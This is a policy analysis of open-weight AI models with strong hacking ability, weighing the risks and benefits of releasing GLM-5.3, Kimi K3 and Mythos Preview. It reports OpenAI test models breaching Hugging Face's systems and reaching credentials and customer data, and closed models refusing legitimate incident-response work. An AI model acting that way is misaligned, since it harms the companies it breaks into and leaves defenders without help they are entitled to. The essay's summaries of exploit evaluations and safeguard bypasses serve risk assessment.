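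Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best.

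The two-week wait probably did little to inform the decision, because Z.ai announced its length in advance and made little allowance for a finding that would stop the release. The controls Z.ai strengthened were also of limited use once the weights were public.

### How similar the models are

In Anthropic's direct comparison, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so the 1.5-point gap is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. Testers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards far more easily than those on Anthropic's hosted models, though The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that some other closed models have many weaknesses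 too.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous, but outside tests support its view of GLM-5.3's ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published an assessment on 17 September that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable with attack code as its predecessor. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model carried out complex attacks in multi-stage simulations run by Irregular, a security research firm.

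| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Find known vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two closed models |
| Anthropic | Build a working exploit | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Develop exploit code | More than twice its predecessor's ability | GLM-5.2 |
| Irregular | Complete an attack with several stages | 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | Best open model Irregular had tested |

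GLM-5.3 did much better at finding known flaws than at completing whole attacks. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result makes sense because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it and then move through the victim's network.

The scoring method also affects how capable a model looks. NIST explains that another test, ExploitBench, gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran this test on 41 tasks, gave credit for partial progress and, for each task, combined everything the model achieved across three revisions. This is more generous than counting finished exploits, so a high score doesn't mean that the model usually completes one.

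The Japanese result is the most useful for estimating what the release added, because GLM-5.2 was already public. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the two models share a base model and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. A well-funded attacker could have tried to train GLM-5.2 the same way, but publishing GLM-5.3 gave everyone else the improved model without their having to pay for that training.

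### Target risks and countervailing risks

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener studied measures that reduce one danger but increase another. In their terms, the target risk is the danger a decision-maker wants to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one that the measure creates or increases. They sort countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The last column applies their scheme to a developer that withholds a hacking model.

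| Type of tradeoff | Harm | People affected | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same people | A company is safe from attackers using the model but is hacked through a flaw the model would have found |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | A company sends its confidential code to a hosted service because it can't run the model itself |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Other people | Attackers turn from organisations with access to the model to organisations without it |
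| Risk transformation | Different kind | Other people | The few companies that control the model gain power over customers and competitors |

Graham and Wiener would have decision-makers compare risks by how likely and severe they are, how many people they affect, how certain the evidence is, when the harm would occur, and whether the risks are fairly distributed. They thought decision-makers often neglect countervailing risks because the people who bear them have no say in the decision. A small hospital outside Glasswing, for example, had no say in who could use Mythos Preview.

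Unlike the strong precautionary principle, risk–risk analysis requires the decision-maker to find out which risk is larger. The decision-maker also looks for what Graham and Wiener call risk-superior options, which reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risk.

### Applying the analysis to Mythos Preview

The risk was that criminals and hostile states would use the model to break into computers. Just Security argues that the main danger was the model's ability to exploit flaws without human help, perhaps within minutes or hours of finding them. This work normally takes experts a long time, so with the model's help, many more governments and criminal groups might have become capable of advanced attacks.

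The size of this risk depends on what attackers could already use. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found similar gains in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Lawfare notes that GPT-5.5 was widely available while the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies. It also describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, searched for unknown flaws using software that coordinates older commercial and open models. Anthropic therefore couldn't keep this kind of ability from everyone by withholding one model.

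But GPT-5.5 is a hosted model, and publishing the weights of Mythos would have given up the control that hosting allows. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals will gain more from good models they can run in private than from the most powerful one. A criminal operation has many stages, and a private model can help with most of them without anyone watching. This is a reason to withhold weights, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was right to refuse ordinary customers a monitored service. People who argue about "releasing Mythos" often treat these two decisions as one.

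The risks of restricting Mythos fell mainly on organisations without access to it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and likely to make security worse in the long run. Some of these organisations had alternatives, however. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Aisle, a security firm, said its own system did better than Mythos in several tests, though it had a commercial interest in saying so. OpenAI had also just made its specialised security model more capable and less likely to refuse requests.

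Alternatives reduce both the benefit and the harm of withholding, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose releasing Mythos's weights in April would have enabled 50 extra serious break-ins a month and helped defenders outside Glasswing prevent 30 a month. Withholding the weights for five months would then prevent a net 5 × (50 − 30) = 100 break-ins. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when they are varied.

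| Situation | Break-ins the open model adds per month | Break-ins it prevents per month | Net number prevented by withholding for five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model exists | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Other models already give attackers and defenders 80% of the help | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Monitored services give defenders 80% of the help and attackers 40% | 30 | 6 | 120 |
| No similar model exists, and defenders gain more than attackers | 50 | 60 | −50 |

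In the third case, hosted services strengthen the argument for withholding weights because they help defenders more than attackers. That advantage depends on defenders being able to use the services, and in July 2026 a company under attack often could not.

### The breach of Hugging Face

AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached internal credentials, a database, some source code and five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

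Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models without the safeguards it uses in its products, according to its technical report. The main model was a research prototype that only OpenAI had. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was no malicious intent.

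This breach, which open weights did not cause, is evidence that a developer can lose control of a model during its own tests. Keeping the weights private does not prevent that.

The investigation is better evidence about open models. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's report, which says the team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they "refused a large part of that work". The team then switched to an open model from Z.ai. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* identifies it as GLM-5.2 and attributes the refusals to safety filters, which could not distinguish investigators analysing the attackers' commands and code from people carrying out an attack. SecureWorld also reports that the closed models could not process the data at all, which is a stronger claim than Hugging Face's.

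Hugging Face's account therefore supports both parts of the claim: closed models' safeguards hindered its investigators, and an open model helped them. But that model was GLM-5.2, which was already public before the attack, so the case is not evidence that investigators needed the extra hacking ability of GLM-5.3.

The benefit also depends on what alternatives Hugging Face had. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme in July, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But many victims will not have applied before their first serious attack, and some will not want to send the evidence to an outside company, especially one whose models had broken in, as OpenAI's had here.

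Delangue concludes that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated. One investigation can't establish how often open models help defenders or how much damage that help prevents.

### What defenders did with the delay

Just under five months passed between Anthropic's announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. This is within the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured for other recent open models. Whether the delay protected anyone depends on what defenders did in that time.

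Glasswing partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find their first 10,000 vulnerabilities in about six weeks, or more than 200 a day. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes Firefox bugs that the model found, including one that automated testing had missed for years. It says AI analysis was especially useful for a class of flaws that older methods seldom catch.

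But finding a flaw protects users only once the software maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix. By late May, partners were finding flaws faster than software makers could patch them. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5% to 6% of known vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, so most of the 10,000 flaws might never have caused harm.

Suppose makers fixed 60% of the 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 came out, and users installed 70% of those fixes. The number of harmful flaws closed in time would be:

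10,000 × 60% × 70% × 5.5% = 231

If models make exploits so easy to develop that attackers use 20% of flaws instead of 5.5%, the figure rises to 840. Only the 10,000 and the 5.5% come from evidence, and a single flaw in popular software can matter more than hundreds of others. Still, the number of vulnerabilities found is much larger than the number of attacks prevented.

The other 30% of the fixes would not yet have reached users, leaving them exposed to 1,800 flaws that makers had already repaired. Those users could be in more danger than before, because a published fix helps attackers find the flaw. Security researchers call the delay before users receive a fix the patch gap. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits for 8. It also built working exploits for 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's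 public models could also build such exploits with their safeguards off, though less often.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the same gap. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the model turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The tests showed that researchers could use the model this way. They did not measure how many criminals were doing so, but the low price makes it more likely that some would.

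Glasswing's head start helped users only when the fixes reached them before attackers had a similar model. Publishing fixes for thousands of flaws also increases the danger to users who update slowly, such as hospitals with old equipment. This is a risk transfer in Graham and Wiener's sense, because it protects users with up-to-date software while making others easier targets.

The delay may still have been useful. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model before partners had fixed anything with it. The evidence from Firefox shows that at least one major software maker used its early access, and there were about 50 partners. But the benefit probably came from far fewer important fixes than the headline figure suggests, and nobody has counted the attacks they prevented.

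### The October disclosures

In October 2026, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". The vulnerabilities included one known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes these events in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects. He also mentions reports of overworked emergency response teams and of a suspected theft of billions from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

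Most of these events can't be attributed to open weights. A disclosure means that someone has reported a flaw, often one found with an AI model, and doesn't show that an attacker has exploited the flaw. People who find flaws usually give the maker time to prepare a fix before disclosing them, so a flaw disclosed in October may have been found in the summer, perhaps with a closed model. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies suffered many thefts before capable AI existed, so one more theft is weak evidence about AI of any kind.

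In August, researchers at Dream, a security company, found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model, and open-source agents can run on closed models, though they are easily confused with open-weight models. The release of GLM-5.3's weights could not have contributed to the attack, because the researchers reported the attack before Z.ai published the weights.

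Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. This work is valuable, but Z.ai could have done it without publishing any weights. A discovery counts as a marginal benefit of the release only if other people made it because they had the weights.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 and test results such as Epoch's remain clearly tied to open weights. The first is a real benefit and the second is evidence of a possible harm, but neither allows an estimate of the total effect. Attacks will be harder to attribute to open models than benefits, because a company that has defended itself with one may say so, while a criminal who runs one at home has no user account for anyone to inspect.

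### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

Lambert had been sceptical of the alarm from the beginning. In April he argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people had to consider what it would take to build and run such a large model before judging the danger of an open version. But even then he thought the risk was more tangible than those people had earlier feared from open models, since everyone knew computer systems were vulnerable.

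On 6 October, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 release, he went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He thought there would have been clearly more security incidents, but that they would have accelerated an existing trend without creating a new level of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same ability and little had publicly changed. Blanco reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

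Lambert later listed the warnings he was disputing. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert thought was closer to a reasonable description.

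Anthropic warned about what could happen, and a quiet month does little to refute that. Wiblin's claim was much stronger, but it concerned criminals getting the model in April, before Glasswing partners had used it to fix their software. GLM-5.3 arrived after months of these fixes. If they prevented a disaster, September would have looked much the same as if no disaster had ever been likely. Lambert's evidence fits both explanations, so it supports a claim about publishing in August better than one about publishing in April.

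Five weeks without a visible catastrophe are still some evidence. Suppose someone initially thinks there is an even chance that open models of this ability are catastrophic. If they are, the person expects a 50% chance of a conspicuous attack within five weeks, and otherwise a 5% chance. After seeing no such attack, the person should lower the probability to:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

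This is a large change, but it still leaves good reason for concern. If serious attacks take months to prepare, the person might have expected only a 15% chance of seeing one so soon, so the probability would fall only to about 47%.

After the October disclosures, Lambert wrote that he was not a security expert and largely stood by his argument, but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to have to change how it works, at considerable cost, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He still did not expect a collapse, and used Epoch's Firefox result to explain why. An attacker with that exploit would also have to set up a website and get people to visit it before doing any harm.

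The disagreement is partly about what counts as a disaster. Someone who had feared that power stations and banks would stop working could reasonably be relieved by October, but months of urgent repairs might be bad enough for someone responsible for a small company's computers. Lambert took the strain on response teams as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but the extra work caused by faster hacking is a harm even if the teams succeed. An assessment should count that harm and estimate how much of it open models caused.

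Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers another reason to tolerate such releases. It expects hacking to cause visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, that society can respond to. An AI takeover might give no such warning, so waiting to see would be a bad policy for that risk. The distinction is useful, but visible damage can guide decisions about weights only if people can tell which damage came from an open model, and even then they can change only the next release.

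### Options that reduce both risks

Some policies would help defenders without giving the weights to everyone. Anthropic could have offered monitored access to more organisations, as it proposed to do for another 70 companies. A developer could approve incident response teams in advance, so that safety filters don't block their work during an attack. Z.ai offers to scan the code of open-source projects with a GLM model. Volunteer maintainers can get a list of bugs without a computer powerful enough to run the model, and Z.ai keeps control of how people use the model.

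These options are plausibly risk-superior to Glasswing alone, but they have limits. A larger group of approved users is more likely to include someone who misuses or leaks access. Some companies can't send confidential code to an outside service, especially one in another country. An open model may be their only practical choice, though an older, less dangerous one might be good enough, as it was for Hugging Face.

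Faster updates would reduce the harm from both open and closed models, and Anthropic recommends them. They would also make a delay before release more useful, because more people would have the fixes when the weights came out. A developer could wait to publish the weights until most users had installed fixes for the serious flaws its partners had found. For a model that finds flaws as quickly as Mythos Preview did, the wait would probably be much longer than two weeks.

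The developer would gain less by waiting if someone else was about to publish a similar model. Lawfare observed earlier in 2026 that open models were improving quickly at security tasks and researchers were getting better at using them. Both trends shorten the time a company can give defenders by withholding its model. But if every developer publishes because it expects another to do so, defenders may lose months they would have had if all the developers had waited.

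## Kimi K3 and its rivals: what one more open model adds

In the summer of 2026, open models arrived so quickly that each had close rivals. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July, and GLM-5.3 followed about a month later. When similar models are already available, a developer can argue that one more release will do little harm, but the same reasoning suggests that it will also bring little benefit.

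### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could do

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release on 16 June. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI also gives percentage scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model about two months older, and comparing the two open models shows what GLM-5.2 added.

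| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Change | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | about 32 | 39.3 | +7 | 70.5 |
| Fixing faults in software | 73.6 | 75.3 | +1.7 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | −2.1 | 78.0 |
| Science olympiad problems | 73.5 | 74.5 | +1.0 | 79.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90.4 | 91.4 | +1.0 | 95.5 |

The differences in useful work are all within the margins of error. The gain in hacking looks larger, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the exercises. On these tests, GLM-5.2 added more to what an attacker could do than to ordinary work. The tests may understate its benefits, because defenders also use hacking skills and Z.ai built the model for longer tasks than most of these. But Z.ai's own figures would have led an assessor to overestimate them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude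 Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI had kept private.

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 scored 32% on developing exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20.

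The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

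Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar conclusion from separate tests. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of its long attack scenarios. K3 could solve some of them, a few months after the first closed models did, but the best closed models were still more reliable over a long operation.

K3 was the best open model at hacking for only about a month, until GLM-5.3 overtook it. Any risk K3 added by being the best therefore also lasted about a month, except from attackers who had built their tools around it and saw no reason to switch.

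### How far open models lag

UK AISI estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI trusts the short-task result more because it has many more short tasks than simulated networks.

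Other measurements differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber ability. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so that gap has not obviously narrowed. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days.

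The lag between open and closed models limits how far a new open model can raise the best capabilities openly available. A model that only equals GLM-5.3 leaves the lag unchanged, but one that equals the best closed model would immediately give attackers capabilities they would otherwise have waited months for.

### The symmetry argument

If a developer publishes a model nearly identical to one that is already public, the release adds almost no risk and almost no benefit, because attackers and hospitals already have a substitute. Both effects shrink as the available substitute gets closer to the new model.

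Developers can easily make the mistake of comparing their model with existing open models when they assess its risks but not its benefits. They may say that the model adds little risk because similar open models exist, then list privacy, research access and independence from a few large companies as benefits, though these come from having open models at all. A hospital that could already run Kimi K3 on its own machines does not gain privacy from the next model. OpenAI came close to this mistake with gpt-oss, whose benefits it never measured.

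Closed models also reduce a new open model's added benefits more than its added harms. Many users can do their work with a closed model instead, while an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has fewer alternatives. The added benefits therefore depend on what almost every other model already offers, while the added harms depend mainly on what other open models already make possible.

### What users gain from variety

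The symmetry argument works best if people care only about how good a model is, but users also care about whether they can run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory takes 18 chips of the kind that can run gpt-oss-120b on its own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top of a general index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. A new model could therefore be much weaker than K3 and still be the best one a small clinic can run.

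More models can also mean lower prices and more capacity. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. When DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, customers could switch to other open models. But Moonshot's licence imposes commercial obligations on large companies that sell access to K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. These obligations weaken price competition without hindering misuse.

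Some users need a model that the leading developers have little reason to make. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. K3 could not replace those speech models just by scoring higher on coding tests.

Others need a supplier they trust. Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, a US model, on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on a leading coding test by 77.9% to 74.2%, but that gap doesn't matter to a US company that refuses to use Chinese models. The relevant comparison for such a company is with earlier US open models, and Ergo beat all of them on Amazon's seven coding tests.

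An open model can also serve as a backup, because nobody can switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the next day (Lambert 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*).

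Each further backup is worth less, though. If two backups each have an independent 5% chance of being unavailable when needed, both will be unavailable 0.25% of the time. A third reduces that to 0.0125%, which is hardly worth paying for. A third backup is worth more if the first two could fail for the same reason. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. A single US government order could stop American companies from using any of the seven, and a US model such as Ergo protects against that.

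### What attackers gain from variety

A gang trying to break into one well-defended bank has little use for anything but the strongest model it can get. A criminal who will settle for any badly defended company may prefer a cheaper model. UK AISI estimated that, at listed prices, a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $4,600, an attacker could make 100 attempts with GLM or nearly 3,900 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek did worse on that network, so the extra attempts would help mainly against easier targets.

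Small models are useful to attackers for the same reason they are useful to clinics: people without servers can run them privately. A new model can also be average at most tasks but unusually capable in one dangerous field, such as virology.

A new release can also improve the best open model for general work without improving the best one for hacking. Moonshot says it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by cutting hacking data before publishing the model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If this worked, K3.1 Pro is an example of such a release. Outsiders should test Moonshot's claim before giving it credit, because OpenAI's similar attempt with biology data had no obvious effect on gpt-oss.

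### An example with two existing models and a newcomer

Suppose a large and a small open model already exist, and a developer wants to publish one of medium strength that fits on one chip. The invented scores below show how much good each user would get from each model and how much harm each attacker would do with it. Everyone uses whichever model suits them best.

| | Large model | Small model | Newcomer | Newcomer adds |
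|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: software firm with servers | 60 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Benefit: clinic with one chip | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Benefit: school teaching in a minority language | 10 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Harm: gang with servers | 40 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Harm: lone criminal with one chip | 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

If only the best model counts, the firm and the gang are the only rows that matter:

Added value = best score with the newcomer − best score without it

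This gives 60 − 60 = 0 for benefit and 40 − 40 = 0 for harm. If variety counts, the assessor adds up the last column and gets 35 units of benefit and 15 of harm. Users and attackers may also differ in how much variety matters to them.

| For whom variety counts | Added benefit | Added harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Users and attackers | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Users only | 35 | 0 | +35 |
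| Attackers only | 0 | 15 | −15 |

The third row would be right if the lone criminal could rent a server and run the large model, but the clinic could not put patients' records on a rented machine. The last row would be right if closed services already met the clinic's and the school's needs but refused to help the criminal. An assessor can check both possibilities by asking clinics what they use now and looking at what hardware criminals have rented in past cases.

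Measuring benefit and harm against different baselines would inflate the result. In a world without open models, the newcomer would bring 50 + 50 + 25 = 125 units of benefit. Subtracting the 15 units of harm it adds to the present world gives +110, but the developer's actual choice is worth +20.

### Whether US open models displace Chinese ones

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. He says that if it abandoned open weights, Chinese models would spread through the rest of the world and the risks would get worse. In his view, closed US models could not stop this, because many customers want cheaper models they can modify and run themselves. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance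 and safety, and to pay only once the models are delivered.

A good US model could well change which models ordinary customers use. A hospital normally settles on one or two models, so it may drop a Chinese one when a good US one appears. The benefit is then the difference in safety or trust between the two models, not the full value of the US model.

Attackers can still use Kimi K3 no matter how many hospitals switch to Ergo, so a safer US model would reduce misuse only indirectly. Chinese developers might publish less if they lost customers, or they might copy American methods for removing dangerous abilities. Hedlin compares such copying to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. It would be valuable, but it depends on removal methods that nobody has yet made hard to undo.

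Hedlin's two aims are also in some tension. A US model has to be about as good as K3.1 Pro or better to displace it, but to add little risk, it must not be better at hacking or biology than the open models attackers already have. It can meet both conditions only if developers can improve useful abilities separately from dangerous ones, which Moonshot says it did. If they can't, a subsidy for the best open model also pays for the best open hacking tool.

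### Whether open models slow the frontier

Scientific American reports that after Moonshot unveiled K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that a world dominated by open models could become "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI mainly sells closed models, so it has an obvious interest in the question, but open models do raise a serious economic concern. Leading companies fund research from revenue and from investors who expect revenue later. If open models take their customers or force down their prices, these companies may have less to spend on the next generation of models.

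Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe fears that good, cheap open models will make AI models interchangeable and ruin the leading companies' margins. They think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding work that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. Prices are under some pressure. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, both closed models. Amazon has also started competing to sell cheaper AI to businesses (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*).

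It is much less clear that this has slowed anything. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers were actually saving at most $1.23 billion a year by using open models in 2025, less than 2% of Anthropic's later revenue. The figure must be higher now, but the leading companies have kept growing. Competition could even speed them up, since a company whose older models face cheap rivals has more reason to release a better one quickly.

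If open models slow frontier AI development, people will disagree about whether that is a benefit or a harm. Suppose customers save $10 billion, and the leading companies would have spent $4 billion of that on research. The saving is mostly a transfer from companies to customers, so it largely cancels out in a total for society, leaving the effect of $4 billion less research. Someone who expects that research to produce medicines would count its loss as a harm, while someone who shares Greenblatt's view that faster AI progress is probably bad would count it as a benefit.

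An assessor should therefore list this effect separately and check whether the verdict depends on counting it as a benefit or a harm. For a single release it often won't, because when several good open models already compete on price, one more usually takes little additional revenue from the leading companies.

### What one country's restraint achieves

On Raschka's figures, if every US developer had kept its weights private, the best open model in early December 2026 would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had kept theirs private instead, and no third country had a better model, the best would have been Ergo, and open models would have been 177 days behind the frontier rather than 93. These figures are for general ability, and the results could differ for hacking or biology.

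A rival's plan to publish an equivalent model is not enough reason for a developer to publish first, though people often conclude that it is. Suppose a release would add 10 units of harm and 6 of benefit each month until the rival published. If the rival is four months away, withholding the model avoids 40 units of harm and loses 24 of benefit, a net gain of 16. If the rival is one month away, the net gain is only 4, but withholding is still better. The rival's plans make the decision matter less, but they don't change which choice is right unless they affect benefits and harms differently or withholding causes a loss that doesn't depend on the length of the delay, such as losing customers for good.

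Withholding a model achieves more if the rival would otherwise have learned from it, as Mowshowitz worried rivals would from gpt-oss. In the example, if withholding the model delayed the rival from the fourth month to the sixth, the net gain would rise from 16 to 24. Withholding achieves less if customers move to a developer that takes fewer precautions, as Hedlin fears.

A government can't do much about foreign weights once they are public. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if governments apply them before developers lose control of the models. Alternatively, the countries that publish the strongest models could agree on limits. Hedlin thinks the United States would be more credible in such talks if it had advanced open models of its own, because China might otherwise see the proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. With Ergo, the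 United States now has a model it could offer to put under the same rules. But China would be giving up the better open models, so it might want something else in return.

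## The July 2026 open letter: who gains and who bears the harm

The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also set off a political dispute. Some US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, and on 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. The signers wrote at length about spreading the gains from AI, but did not discuss who would bear the harm. A net assessment can also leave this out, because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. A release can do more good than harm in total even if the people it harms get almost none of the good.

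### The letter and its signers

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then used his first post on X to share the letter, which mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

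The signers argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They expect competition to lower prices, and they expect customers to keep control of their data instead of depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a wide community can find and fix a model's faults. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tests.

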